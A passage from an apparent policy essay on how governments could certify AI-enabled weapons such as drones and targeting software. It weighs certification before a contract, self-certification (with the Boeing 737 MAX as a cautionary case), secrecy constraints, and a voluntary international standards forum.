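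They recommend a special route for AI within the pathway, with required plans for data, retraining, rollback and oversight. This seems worthwhile because Directive 3000.09 leaves out programs that recommend targets, so the purchasing rules may be the only ones that require a plan for oversight. The Senate committee was also unhappy with the pathway. *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) includes a section limiting some funds until the Pentagon reports on how it uses the pathway and revises the pathway.

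### Certification before a contract

A stricter approach would require a certificate before a company could win a contract, while the government's bargaining power is strongest. Once a service has paid for a drone, trained its units and retired the old equipment, officials will be reluctant to reject the drone over a disappointing test.

The finished weapon usually doesn't exist when the government awards the contract. Certifiers could assess the company's methods, such as how it labels data and tracks versions, or test a prototype. Neither would establish how the final product performs. Certification before award could screen out careless developers, but the final version would need a second certificate before fielding.

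The Pentagon already does something similar for cybersecurity. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in a rule that companies must reach a certain level of security to win many contracts. Companies assess themselves at the lowest level, while higher levels can require outside or government assessors. The Pentagon announced the scheme in 2019, about six years before it reached contracts. If a scheme for AI took as long, the models its standards were written for would be out of use by the time it began.

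Even once a scheme is running, slow certification is a serious problem. If Ukrainian drone makers change their software every few weeks, a certificate that takes six months will always apply to an old version. Automatic tests on recordings the makers have not seen would help, and so would certifying the update process instead of each update. A wartime waiver may still be necessary, but it should expire quickly and require testing afterwards.

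Companies that certify their own systems have an interest in passing them, though self-certification would be faster. American aviation regulators delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Self-certification is more defensible for design facts that officials can easily check than for claims about error rates.

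Secrecy limits who else can validate these systems. An outside laboratory would need security clearances and perhaps classified pictures of enemy vehicles. Small companies might wait months for one of the few laboratories that qualified. As with thresholds, the government could keep the detailed results secret and publish only the method, the version tested and whether it passed.

### An international standards body

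Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary international forum. Governments could use it to agree on how to count independent trials or report results by terrain without revealing any test scores. The forum might also avoid some of the deadlock in the United Nations talks, since no single government could stop the others from adopting a better test.

The comparison with internet standards is only partly encouraging, because drone makers have less incentive to comply. A computer that ignores internet protocols cannot communicate with other computers, but a drone whose maker ignores a testing standard still flies and detonates, and it may be cheaper and ready sooner.

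Allies have more reason to cooperate because they fight alongside each other. A British pilot, for example, has a direct interest in how well an American air-defence system recognises British aircraft. Allies could require a common test before connecting a weapon to a shared network. Countries that import weapons could also ask for the test results before buying, which would put some pressure on manufacturers in countries that have not joined.

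This would do little to reassure rivals, who have few ways to check each other's tests. Russia and the United States recently removed a requirement that systems be predictable and reliable from the United Nations text, so neither seems to want outsiders to define those terms. A voluntary standard would be most useful to governments that already want to know whether their weapons work.
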